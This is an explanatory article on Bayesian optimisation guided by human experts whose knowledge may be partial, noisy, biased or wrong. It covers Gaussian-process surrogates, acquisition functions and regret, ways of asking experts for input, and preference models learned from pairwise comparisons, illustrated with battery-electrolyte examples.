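# Optimisation with human guidance that may be incomplete or wrong

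## Optimising an expensive process with an expert's help

Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for finding the best setting of a process when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. It uses a model fitted to the earlier measurements to choose the next one. One branch of the field also draws on a human expert's knowledge, which can reduce the number of measurements needed but can waste measurements if it is wrong.

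Choosing a battery electrolyte is a typical case. The electrolyte is the liquid that carries lithium ions between a battery's electrodes, and a chemist who wants a better one must decide which salts, solvents and additives to use and in what proportions. Testing a recipe can take many charge and discharge cycles, and one test may not be enough. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of automated materials research, describes a campaign in which researchers tested selected recipes repeatedly because performance varied so much from cell to cell. The chemist knows which salts matter and roughly how much salt is too much, but cannot write a formula that predicts a recipe's performance.

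Dave, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning*, used a robot to tackle a small version of this problem. It mixed one lithium salt with three carbonate solvents and measured each mixture's conductivity. The team estimated that testing all of the more than 1,000 allowed mixtures would take 60 days. With Bayesian optimisation choosing the mixtures, the robot found six good electrolytes in 42 experiments over two working days. Conductivity is quick to measure by the standards of the field. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, estimate that a typical materials experiment takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, which limits researchers to less than 0.1% of the feasible designs.

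The quantity to maximise, here conductivity, is the objective. One costly measurement of it is a trial.

### How the optimiser picks a trial

In Bayesian optimisation, the laboratory first makes a few trials, often at random settings. The optimiser fits a statistical model, the surrogate, to all the results so far and uses it to score every allowed setting with an acquisition function. This formula favours settings that have good predicted results or high uncertainty. The laboratory tests the setting with the highest score and adds the result to the data. The optimiser then refits the surrogate, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

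The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown values of the objective at any finite set of settings as jointly normal, with a correlation that depends on how alike the settings are. The function that fixes this correlation is the kernel. For a kernel k, past settings X, past results y and measurement noise of variance s², the mean and variance at a new setting x are

μ(x) = k(x,X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ y

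σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x,X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ k(X,x)

where K holds the kernel's values between all pairs of past settings and I is the identity matrix. (The formulas assume a prior mean of zero; with any other, one subtracts it from the results first and adds it back afterwards.) The mean is a weighted sum of past results, in which similar settings generally count for most. The variance starts at its prior level and shrinks near past trials. The results y do not appear in the second formula, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends on where the trials were and not on how they came out.

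An optimiser that always tested the setting with the highest mean would tend to settle on the first decent peak it found. One that always tested the most uncertain setting would map the whole space, hopeless regions included. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed a compromise, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a multiple κ of the standard deviation to the mean:

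UCB(x) = μ(x) + κ σ(x)

An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose only the salt concentration varies. Before any trial, the surrogate has a mean of 10 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) everywhere, with a standard deviation of 2 mS/cm. It uses the common squared-exponential kernel, in which the correlation between settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), with a length-scale ℓ of 0.3 mol of salt per kilogram of solvent. One trial at 1.0 mol/kg gives 12 mS/cm, treated as exact. The table compares two candidates for the next trial.

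| Salt (mol/kg) | Correlation with the trial | Mean | Standard deviation | UCB, κ = 1 | UCB, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 11.89 | 0.65 | 12.54 | 13.19 |
| 1.6 | 0.14 | 10.27 | 1.98 | 12.25 | 14.23 |

The predicted conductivity is much higher at 1.1 than at 1.6. With κ = 2, the setting at 1.6 still scores higher, because its conductivity could plausibly be much higher than anything likely at 1.1. Below a κ of about 1.2, the setting at 1.1 scores higher. If the laboratory tests 1.6 and gets a disappointing 9.5, the score there drops from 14.23 to 9.5, since no uncertainty remains. The prediction at 1.1 also falls, from 11.89 to 11.80, because the kernel correlates the two settings.

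Srinivas and colleagues used a schedule for κ in their proof. With 1,000 candidate settings and a 10% chance that the proof's guarantee fails, it gives a κ of about 4.4 at the first trial and 5.8 at the fortieth. Yu and colleagues note that practitioners often tune κ instead.

A chemist watching this example might well have objected to the trial at 1.6. According to Dave and colleagues, chemists already knew that conductivity in standard electrolytes of this kind peaks at a moderate salt concentration, and the robot's search focused on the range between 0.7 and 1.3 mol/kg. The surrogate above does not encode this prior knowledge, so the optimiser had to run a trial to learn what the chemist could have told it.

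### Measuring how well a search went

Researchers score a search by its regret, the shortfall from the best possible value. Suppose the best achievable conductivity is 13.7 and four trials have true values of 9.8, 12.1, 11.0 and 13.2. Their shortfalls are 3.9, 1.6, 2.7 and 0.5. Simple regret counts only the best setting found, so it is 0.5. Cumulative regret is the sum of all four shortfalls, which is 8.7, or about 2.2 per trial.

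A chemist who wants one good recipe cares about simple regret, since a poor mixture in the test rig does no harm beyond its cost. Most of the theory concerns cumulative regret, but the two are connected because the best trial can never be worse than the average one. If the average shortfall goes to zero, so does the simple regret. This is why researchers try to prove that cumulative regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of trials. If it grows like the square root of that number, four times as many trials halve the average shortfall.

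Srinivas and colleagues proved the first such bounds for Gaussian process optimisation. With high probability, the cumulative regret of UCB after T trials is at most of the order of √(T β γ). Here β is the square of κ at trial T, and γ is the maximum information gain, the most information that any T measurements could give about the objective. The proof assumes that the objective is either a random draw from the Gaussian process in use or smooth in a sense that the kernel defines.

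For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, the bound grows like √(T (log T)^(d+1)). This growth is sublinear, but the bound on the average shortfall shrinks slowly. In three dimensions, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors, it falls only from 2.2 at 40 trials to 1.5 at 1,000. Such a bound describes a search's long-run behaviour and is a poor guide to a campaign of 40 experiments. The same caution applies to the no-harm guarantees in later work, which are proofs that bad expert advice cannot worsen the long-run convergence rate. The optimiser also cannot compute its regret during a search, because that requires the best possible value, which nobody knows.

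### Four conditions of an expert's knowledge

How much an expert can help depends on what is wrong with their knowledge, and there are four conditions to keep apart.

Partial knowledge is correct but covers only some of the variables or some of the space. In the robot experiment, for example, Dave and colleagues picked a baseline electrolyte by intuition, partly for its commercial availability. It had 1.1 mol/kg of salt and a solvent that was 70% ethyl-methyl carbonate. The best mixture the robot found had 0.9 mol/kg of salt and replaced all the ethyl-methyl carbonate with dimethyl carbonate. The intuition was close on the amount of salt but didn't help in choosing the solvent. The baseline's conductivity was 9.8 mS/cm, and the paper reports the best mixture's as 13.7 mS/cm in its text and 12.8 mS/cm in its list of blends.

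When an expert's knowledge is noisy, their answers are right on average, but individual answers vary. For example, a chemist who compares the same two similar mixtures twice may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday.

A systematic error is one that repeats in the same direction. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) includes test problems in which an adviser sometimes makes such errors. In one, the objective is an aerofoil's ratio of lift to drag, but the adviser judges by lift alone. In another, the objective is the yield of an intermediate product in a chemical reactor, but the adviser judges by how much of the starting material has reacted, which is misleading late in the process.

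Adversarial advice is the worst case, in which the expert's answers mislead the search as much as possible, whether or not the expert intends it. Theorists assume this case because a guarantee that holds there also holds for every milder failure. Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024) prove their no-harm guarantee under this assumption in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, and note that honest experts can be confident yet entirely wrong.

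Combining many answers from an expert reduces random error but not bias. Suppose mixture B is better than mixture A, and an unbiased chemist picks B 65% of the time. A majority of 11 independent answers is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose a mistaken theory about solvents leads the chemist to pick A 65% of the time. A majority of 11 answers is then wrong about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is nearly certain to be wrong. Likewise, if n independent numerical estimates each have bias b and random noise of standard deviation s, their average still has bias b, but the standard deviation of its noise falls to s/√n.

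Repetition does not help with partial knowledge either. A chemist with no idea about the solvent ratio will answer at random, and even a thousand random answers contain no information about it. This does little damage as long as the optimiser treats the answers as a sign that the chemist doesn't know. Counting votes is worthless against an adversary, who controls the votes. Even for honest noise, the calculation overstates how much repetition helps, because a person asked the same question twice tends to remember their first answer, so the errors are not independent.

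Many methods nonetheless model the expert's mistakes as noise. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) fit a single surrogate to both an expert's comparisons and the measured results. They acknowledge that the expert's mental model may deviate from the real objective, and that their method treats this deviation as observation noise. This is convenient, and harmless if the deviations have no consistent direction. If they are biased in one direction, each answer reduces the surrogate's uncertainty around a wrong estimate.

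Real experts rarely fit a single condition. The same chemist can be reliable on familiar salts, inconsistent when comparing near-identical mixtures and wrong about a new additive. Blumer and colleagues make the related point that the reliability of advice can differ from region to region, and that nobody knows in advance how reliable it will be.

### Advice about a measurable objective, and preference as the objective

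Asking a person which of two options is better can yield two kinds of information. A chemist's answer about two electrolytes is a hint about conductivity, which an instrument can measure. A person who chooses between two settings of a wearable device may be reporting a preference, which is itself what the optimiser should maximise. Haltia and colleagues distinguish their method, which uses comparisons as evidence about an observable objective, from preferential Bayesian optimisation, which uses them to maximise a hidden preference function.

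An optimiser can use measurements to detect bad advice only if the objective is measurable. If the chemist ranks A above B but B measures clearly better, the optimiser has evidence against the chemist's judgement, and over several trials it can estimate how much to rely on it. The chemist can also learn from the disagreement. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (2024) suggests letting experts revise their labels after seeing the measured results.

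Preferences can't be checked this way. Contradictory answers can reveal noise, for instance when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But if someone consistently favours A, no data can show whether they prefer it or are misreporting what they want, through fatigue or a misread question.

Which situation applies depends more on the choice of objective than on the field or the device. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists both task completion time and user preference among the usual objectives in designing interactive systems. Timing the task can show that a user is wrong about which layout is faster, but not that they are wrong to like the slower one.

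In laboratory problems, the measured quantity is often only part of the goal. Dave and colleagues call conductivity an incomplete objective for fast charging, which also depends on what happens at the surface of the electrode. A chemist who rejects the most conductive mixture may be wrong about its conductivity, or may be right that another mixture would make a better battery. Measuring conductivity alone is not enough to tell which, because it does not test the chemist's judgment about the rest of the battery's performance.

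### Why experts came back, and why their knowledge resists a formula

Xu and colleagues describe a growing trend towards involving humans in Bayesian optimisation, and quote the phrase "taking the human out of the loop", for which enthusiasts used to praise the method. The trend is partly because a standard optimiser begins with no knowledge of the objective, so its early trials are close to random, and an expert can help most then. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites an experiment by Kanarik and colleagues in which expert knowledge sped up the initial phase, while the algorithm alone was more efficient later on. The same paper lists considerations that engineers find hard to encode, such as safety, regulation and whether a process will scale up.

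Trust is another reason to involve the expert. In *Looping in the Human*, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) cite surveys in which most AI researchers preferred to tune their models' settings by hand, even though earlier work had found manual search worse than random search. Their system, CoExBO, asks the expert to choose between two candidate trials and explains both.

One way to use an expert is to write down their knowledge once, as a belief function that scores every setting by how likely it is to be the best. This is hard in practice. With ten levels per variable, three variables already give 1,000 settings to score, and six give a million. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) identifies this need for precision in high-dimensional spaces as the approach's weakness. A compact formula avoids scoring each setting separately,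 but choosing one takes statistical training that most chemists lack. Yu and colleagues add that expert intuition is often tacit or tied to its context.

Adachi and colleagues observe that chemists judge materials by features missing from the optimiser's data, which often holds only a reduced set of variables. A belief function over that reduced set cannot represent the reasons for the chemists' judgements.

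Researchers have therefore looked for forms of input that suit people better. *HapBO* (2026) starts from the view that experts most naturally describe good settings in words, so it compiles their descriptions into a belief function with values between 0 and 1. Haltia and colleagues use comparisons because people rank candidates more reliably than they assign calibrated numbers to them. Comparisons are easier to answer, but each yields at most one bit of information. Xu and colleagues warn that reconstructing an expert's whole belief function statistically can take too many questions, while asking for exact figures demands a precision that experts at the edge of their field do not have.

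## Choosing what to ask the expert

A question to an expert can take many forms, from "where do you think the best setting is?" to "which of these two would you test?". A good form matches what the expert knows, takes little of their time and makes it possible to find out when they are wrong.

The forms also differ in how much information an answer can give the optimiser. Information is usually measured in bits, and one bit halves the possibilities. Suppose a chemist narrows each of three variables to a fifth of its range. The remaining region is 1/125 of the space, so the answer, if right, provides about seven bits, as much as seven comparisons that are always right. A comparison that is right 90% of the time provides only about half a bit, and one that is right 65% of the time about 0.07 of a bit.

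### Where the best setting lies

In the most demanding form, the expert gives a probability distribution over the location of the best setting. *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum* (Souza, Nardi and colleagues, 2020) introduces BOPrO, a system based on such distributions. The paper gives the example of Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. Many Adam users know that its learning rate usually works best within a factor of ten of 0.001, though they can't say what accuracy a new network will reach.

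The expert sketches a curve for each variable, and BOPrO multiplies the curves. This is quick, but it loses any dependence between variables. Suppose a chemist thinks the best electrolyte has either a lot of salt in a thin solvent or a little salt in a thick one, with equal odds. The separate curves give each salt level and each solvent a probability of one half. Their product gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, including the two that the chemist had ruled out. Users can enter a joint distribution instead, but Souza and colleagues expect most not to, and in their tests separate curves could work about as well.

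On standard test problems, BOPrO needed about 15 trials to match what an ordinary optimiser reached in 100. The researchers derived the beliefs they gave BOPrO from the known best settings, so this result shows how much accurate advice helps, but not whether people can give it. In a second test, an expert developer from outside the research team stated beliefs once for three hardware-design problems with seven to ten variables. BOPrO's designs ran 2.68, 1.06 and 10.4 times as fast as the developer's own. Most of that gain may come from the search itself, because an optimiser without the beliefs also did well. On the third problem, BOPrO's final design was 1.28 times as fast as that optimiser's.

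*πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) also takes a number for how confident the expert is in the whole distribution. The distribution must be above zero everywhere, so that the expert cannot exclude any setting. In both systems, the expert's belief loses influence as trials accumulate.

Researchers disagree about whether experts can supply a distribution. Hvarfner and colleagues hold that experts can, while Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *HypBO*, argue that doing so is difficult in many scientific problems. They may disagree because they work in different fields. People who train neural networks tune the same few variables repeatedly, so they have a record to draw on, but a chemist working on a new material does not. Both groups agree that experts think in ranges.

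In HypBO, experts state a hypothesis as ranges and linear relations, such as "between 0.8 and 1.2 mol/kg of salt, with at least twice as much of one solvent as of the other". The method accepts several hypotheses at once, so team members can give conflicting ones. The laboratory tests one random setting in the region each hypothesis describes, and the optimiser then alternates between searching these regions and searching the whole space.

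A mistaken region is easy to spot because its trials stop improving on the best result so far. The search then widens, but it returns to the regions later, so a wrong hypothesis still uses up some trials. A mistaken distribution also produces disappointing trials near its peak, but it is unclear from these trials which variable's curve was wrong. In a simulated search for materials that produce hydrogen from light, Cissé and colleagues found that good hypotheses sped up the search and poor ones did not appear to slow it in the long run.

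### Reacting to a proposed trial

An expert who doesn't know where the best setting is may still see that a particular proposal is poor. *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation* (A V, Rana and colleagues, 2022) assumes the expert knows how quickly the objective changes with each variable, but not where it peaks. If conductivity changes slowly with temperature, for example, a chemist would learn little from a trial at nearly the same temperature as the last one, and can move the proposal further away.

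The laboratory tests the corrected setting, and the optimiser refits its kernel so that this setting would have scored higher than the one it proposed. Each correction takes the expert some thought and uses up a trial, but it produces a measurement and changes the length-scales used in every later prediction. If the correction was a mistake, the measurement will usually show it.

In a second version, the expert names one good point and one bad point. The optimiser then adjusts the kernel to widen the gap between the two points' acquisition scores, as long as the kernel still fits the measurements nearly as well as before. The expert doesn't have to choose the trial, but the laboratory may never test the named points, so a mistake can go unnoticed for longer.

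The main experiments used simulated experts that had a well-fitted kernel from the start and intervened every third trial. Few real experts know the structure of their problem this well. When tuning a classifier on credit data, ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached an error of 18.1%. Adding the expert's suggested settings to the data lowered it to 14.5%, and refitting the kernel as well lowered it to 12.7%. On sonar data, the suggestions alone did not help (8.4% against 8.2%), but refitting the kernel as well lowered the error to 6.5%.

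The easiest response for the expert is to accept or reject the proposed setting, because they only have to judge whether it deserves a trial. COBOL, the system of Xu and colleagues, takes this input. An answer carries at most one bit, and on average less than half a bit if the expert accepts 90% of proposals. A rejection also gives no alternative to test. If the expert accepts a poor setting, the measurement exposes the error, but if they reject a good one, it goes untested and the error stays undetected unless the optimiser sometimes overrides the expert.

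CoExBO asks the expert to compare two candidate settings, which requires only a relative judgement. To check an answer fully, the laboratory would have to test both settings, which takes twice as many experiments as testing one. If it tests only the preferred setting, the optimiser has to check the answer against the surrogate's prediction for the other.

Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, have the expert choose each experiment from a small set of candidates. Their method computes candidates that score well on the acquisition function and differ clearly from one another. A choice among four gives up to two bits of information. The expert needs only to recognise a good option, and a poor choice does little harm by the surrogate's estimate, because all the candidates score well. They must differ because four nearly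 identical recipes would leave the expert nothing to decide. Reading all the options takes time, and the laboratory learns nothing directly about those the expert passes over.

### Properties that no instrument measures

*Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (A V, Shilton and colleagues, 2024) asks experts about features missing from the optimiser's data. Its example is a spacecraft shield made of two plates, the first meant to shatter incoming debris and the second to absorb the fragments. An engineer can compare images of two damaged shields and say which shattered the debris better, even though there is no measurement of this.

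The BOAP system collects such comparisons separately for each property and fits a preference model to each set. The surrogate takes these models' predictions as inputs alongside the original variables. The expert must know which properties matter and be able to rank designs on them, but doesn't need to know how the properties combine into the objective.

The method needs many answers because the expert must first compare every pair of initial trials on each property. With five variables, there are eight initial trials, which make 28 pairs. Two properties therefore require 56 answers before the optimiser picks its first setting.

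No measurement can directly contradict a claim about shattering, but a useless property can be detected because it doesn't improve predictions of the objective. BOAP therefore keeps a second surrogate without the expert's inputs. Before each trial, it uses whichever surrogate better predicts results held back from the fitting.

With this method, an expert who ranked every pair backwards would do no harm, because the surrogate learns from the trials whether more of a property is good or bad, and a reversed scale preserves the distances between designs. Answers that are wrong at random make the scale less precise and lose information. A V and colleagues tested random errors by flipping answers with a probability of 0.3, and BOAP still beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation on three test functions. It also did better on two sets of battery-manufacturing data. In the battery tests, however, the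 "unmeasurable" properties were recorded quantities such as electrode porosity, and the simulated expert ranked them without error.

### Whether people compare better than they score

Many of these forms rely on the claim that people compare items more reliably than they score them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, 100 workers judged the same kind of items, and each worker was randomly assigned to score them or compare them in pairs. To measure both methods the same way, the researchers converted each worker's scores into comparisons and counted the errors.

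| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
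| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The relevance and tagline tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with each other. In all seven tasks, workers did better when comparing items than when scoring them, though by only two points for taglines. This advantage suggests that people do not compare two items by scoring each one and picking the larger number. Removing personal bias does not explain the advantage, because a worker who scores everything too high still puts the items in the right order. The time savings are harder to interpret because a worker who judges items in pairs may give only half as many answers, so the saving per answer could be much smaller than it appears in the table.

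A comparison discards the size of the difference, so fewer errors do not guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues pooled the answers of five workers at a time and estimated the true values for three of the tasks. For distances between cities, comparisons roughly halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168 on a common scale. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. Comparisons gave better rankings in all three tasks.

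The theory in the same paper explains when comparing pays off. With n answers about d items, the expected squared error per item from scoring is σ_c² d/n, where σ_c² is the variance of the noise in a score. For comparisons with noise variance σ_o², the best achievable error is at most

(5/κ²) σ_o² d/n, with κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]

Here B bounds how far any item's value lies from the average, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both errors depend on n and d in the same way, so neither affects the choice. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. The choice depends on the noise in each kind of answer and the spread of the items. When the items are very far apart, κ is close to zero and comparing does badly, because everyone gives the same answer, which doesn't reveal how big the gap is.

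The bound is too loose to settle most real cases. Since κ is never more than 1/4, the proof guarantees that comparisons do better only if the noise variance of scores is more than 80 times that of comparisons. Shah and colleagues instead suggest trying both forms on a few cases with known answers.

The best choice can also depend on cost. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) considers comparisons that cost three or eight times as much as a rating, and finds that a mixture of the two works best. Ratings quickly give a rough picture but separate the top items poorly, so comparisons are worth the extra cost there. Optimisation has a similar need, because the goal is to find the best settings. But those settings tend to have similar values, so the most useful comparisons are among the hardest to get right.

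The workers in Shah and colleagues' experiments were not specialists. A chemist who reads conductivity meters every day has a better sense of scale than someone guessing the distance between two cities, so comparing may help less in a laboratory. The advantage does seem to extend to AI judges. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from the comparisons of five AI models agreed with human ratings of news items 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did.

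### Descriptions in ordinary language

*HapBO* uses a large language model to turn an expert's description into a belief function, in three steps.

The process starts with a task card, a short text that describes the system, lists each variable with its range, and states the objective and the budget. The expert's knowledge goes on the same card, in their own words. A second card defines a fixed set of shapes for expressing beliefs, including a peak in one variable, a steady trend, a favoured region in two variables, a trade-off line and a region to avoid.

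The language model reads both cards and writes a belief document, in which every statement has a type, a weight and a source. One real document, for the decision-tree classifier XGBoost, favours a learning rate near 0.021 (90% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.1) together with a tree depth near 8 (90% interval roughly 5 to 13). Two other statements, with lower weights, cover the remaining two variables. An expert can read and correct the document before the laboratory runs any trials.

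An ordinary program then compiles the document without using the language model again. Suppose a chemist says that salt works best at about 1.0 mol/kg and is 90% sure that the best value lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The compiler draws a bell curve that is 1 at the peak, 0.26 at 1.3 and below 0.01 at 1.6. It adds the weighted shapes, subtracts the penalties, sets negative totals to zero and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. If the expert knows the values at particular points, the compiler sets those values last.

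The compiler also gives the document a trust level by multiplying a number for the stated confidence by a number for the source. "High" confidence counts as 0.70 and the language model's own knowledge as 0.65, so the XGBoost document gets a trust level of 0.455. Very confident statements from a human expert get 0.90. The trust level rises with stated confidence, whether or not the expert has been right before. During the search, the belief function multiplies the acquisition function within fixed bounds.

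All this happens once, before the first trial. Several rival methods consult a language model during the search. LLAMBO uses one to replace the surrogate and suggest candidates, LGBO uses one to shift the surrogate's predictions at every trial, and BORA uses one to propose regions. *HapBO* compares them on 40 machine-learning tuning problems, with 16 trials each and the same language model throughout.

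| Method | Average shortfall in accuracy (percentage points) | Computing time per trial | Tokens for 16 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| HapBO | 0.26 | 0.2 s | 15,000 |
| BORA | 0.48 | 4.1 s | 4,300 |
| LGBO | 0.53 | 12.4 s | 9,100 |
| LLAMBO | 0.74 | 28.6 s | 1,270,000 |
| Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | 0.92 | 0.2 s | 0 |

HapBO had the smallest average shortfall and ran much faster than the methods with a language model in the loop, although the timings come from different hardware. It did not use the fewest tokens. At these rates, LGBO's token use would exceed that of HapBO's single elicitation after 27 trials, and BORA's would after 57.

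The gain also varied widely between problems. About two thirds of the average gain over ordinary Bayesian optimisation came from random forests, one of the five types of model. The two methods tied on XGBoost, and the ordinary method was slightly ahead on logistic regression. On a solar-plant design problem, HapBO was ahead by less than 0.1%.

In most of these tests, the beliefs came from the language model. The best evidence about using human knowledge comes from a task in which the optimiser had 12 trials to find the electrode that best activates a muscle in a rat. LLAMBO reached 82% of the strongest possible response in the runs it completed, HapBO and LGBO reached 79%, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached 77%. The language model's own beliefs gave HapBO no advantage over the ordinary method. But when an expert added one sentence, saying that the top row and the two outer columns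 of electrodes usually work best, HapBO matched the ordinary method's final result in less than half the trials.

Translation adds a source of error that the other forms avoid. In one experiment, the researchers gave the language model a formula with a correlation of 0.9 with the true objective. The compiled beliefs had an average correlation of only 0.38 with that formula. Stronger language models reproduced the formula more faithfully, but this barely changed the outcome. For all five models tested, the final shortfall was between 0.044 and 0.048 of the shortfall at the first trial, compared with 0.228 without any belief.

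Poor results in the favoured regions reveal mistakes in the description, as they do with a distribution. When the researchers placed the belief at the worst setting of each problem, HapBO started badly and then recovered better than every competing method that used a language model, except BORA. HapBO cannot revise the belief during the search, and a misleading description can still make a short search perform worse than one with no advice.

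### Matching the question to the knowledge

| What the expert knows | Form of question | Information in an answer | Main cost | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely best values and how certain they are | Sketch a probability curve for each variable | Several bits, given once | Some statistical skill | Poor results near the peak |
| Workable ranges and ratios | Name promising regions | Several bits per region | At least one trial per region | Trials in the region stop improving |
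| How quickly the objective changes with each variable | Correct the proposed trial | A new setting and a limit on the kernel | Close attention and one trial | A poor result at the corrected setting |
| Whether a proposal is sensible | Accept or reject it | At most one bit | A moment's thought | Only after a wrong acceptance |
| Which of two settings is better | Compare them | At most one bit | Reading two recipes | Clearly, if the laboratory tests both |
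| What a good option looks like | Choose from a varied batch | Up to two bits for four options | Reading the whole batch | A poor result for the chosen option |
| Why designs work, in terms nobody measures | Compare designs on each property | At most one bit per property | Dozens of answers | The property does not improve predictions |
| Rules of thumb that are easiest to explain | Describe them once in words | Depends on the description | Writing a paragraph and checking its translation | Errors in the document, or poor results in favoured regions |

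## Learning a preference model from comparisons

A comparison shows which of two settings the expert prefers, but not by how much, and it gives no direct information about settings the expert has not seen. A preference model estimates both by assigning every setting a utility, a number for how good the expert thinks the setting is. A formula then converts the utilities of two settings into the probability of each possible answer. Fitting the model means finding utilities that make the expert's actual answers likely.

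### From utilities to answers

Both standard formulas assume that an expert comparing settings x and x′ perceives the utility of each with a fresh random error and picks the setting that seems better. The formulas differ in the distribution they assume for this error.

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assume normal errors with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such errors is also normal, with variance 2σ². Setting x therefore wins with probability

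P(x beats x′) = Φ( [f(x) − f(x′)] / (√2 σ) )

where f is the utility and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probit model. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with scale λ, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x beats x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[f(x) − f(x′)] / λ))

Equivalently, each setting has a strength of exp(f/λ), and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. With utilities of 1.0 and 0.2 and a λ of 1, the strengths are 2.72 and 1.22, so the better setting wins 2.72/3.94 of the time, or 69%. The same rule works for more than two options, and *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an expert who picks one favourite from a set.

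In the probit model, the same two utilities give very different chances depending on the noise.

| σ | Chance that the better setting wins |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 61% |

With σ at about 1.14, the probit model matches the logistic model's 69%, and the two formulas nearly agree for small gaps in utility but differ for large ones. When the utilities differ by 6, the probability of a wrong answer is about 1 in 400 under the logistic model and about 1 in 10,000 under the probit model. A chemist who misreads an easy question will therefore distort a probit model more. Neither formula describes an expert who makes careless mistakes at a constant rate, however easy the question. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) simulates such an expert, who picks the worse option 10% of the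 time.

Comparisons cannot fix the scale of the utilities. Doubling every utility and the noise leaves all the chances unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every utility. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, therefore set the noise to 1 and let the utilities stretch to fit. (They also divide by σ rather than √2σ, so a σ of 1 in their notation gives 79% in the example above.)

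### Extending the answers to unseen settings

Chu and Ghahramani place a Gaussian process over the utilities, as an ordinary optimiser does over the objective. Similar settings then have similar utilities, so comparing two recipes also changes the estimates for similar recipes.

In the salt example, with the same kernel as before and a length-scale of 0.3 mol/kg, every utility has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any answers. The noise in the perceived difference has a variance of 1 (a σ of 0.71). The chemist says that 1.0 mol/kg is better than 1.6.

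| Salt (mol/kg) | Shown to the chemist? | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Yes, preferred | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 1.1 | No | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1.3 | No | 0 | 1 |
| 1.6 | Yes, not preferred | −0.42 | 0.91 |

The chemist has never seen the recipe with 1.1, yet its chance of beating 1.6 in a later comparison rises from 50% to about 70%. The estimate at 1.3 doesn't move, because that setting is equally similar to the winner and the loser. The comparison barely reduces the uncertainty at any setting. It lowers the standard deviation at 1.1 by 6%, while an exact measurement at 1.0 lowered it by two thirds in the earlier example.

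These figures are exact, but only because there is a single answer. With ordinary measurements, the prior and the noise are both normal, and combining them gives another normal distribution with simple formulas for its mean and variance. With comparisons, the distribution of the utilities is proportional to

(normal prior) × Φ(z₁) × Φ(z₂) × … × Φ(zₘ)

where each z is the utility of a winner minus that of the loser, divided by √2σ. Every factor of Φ skews the distribution. Its exact form involves the probability that many correlated normal variables satisfy many inequalities at once, which is hard to compute when there are dozens of answers.

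Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution over utilities with a normal one that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The peak is straightforward to find because there is only one. The result is a little off, since the peak of a skewed distribution is not its average. In the salt example, the Laplace approximation puts the utility gap between the two recipes at 0.71, while the exact average is 0.84. Wu and Gardner use variational inference instead, as do Astudillo and colleagues. This method adjusts a normal distribution until it fits the true one as closely as possible overall.

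The fitted model then predicts the answer for any pair of settings r and s:

P(r beats s) = Φ( (μᵣ − μₛ) / √(2σ² + v) )

Here μ is the estimated utility and v is the model's variance for the difference in utility between the two options. Where the model has little data, v is large and the prediction stays near 50%.

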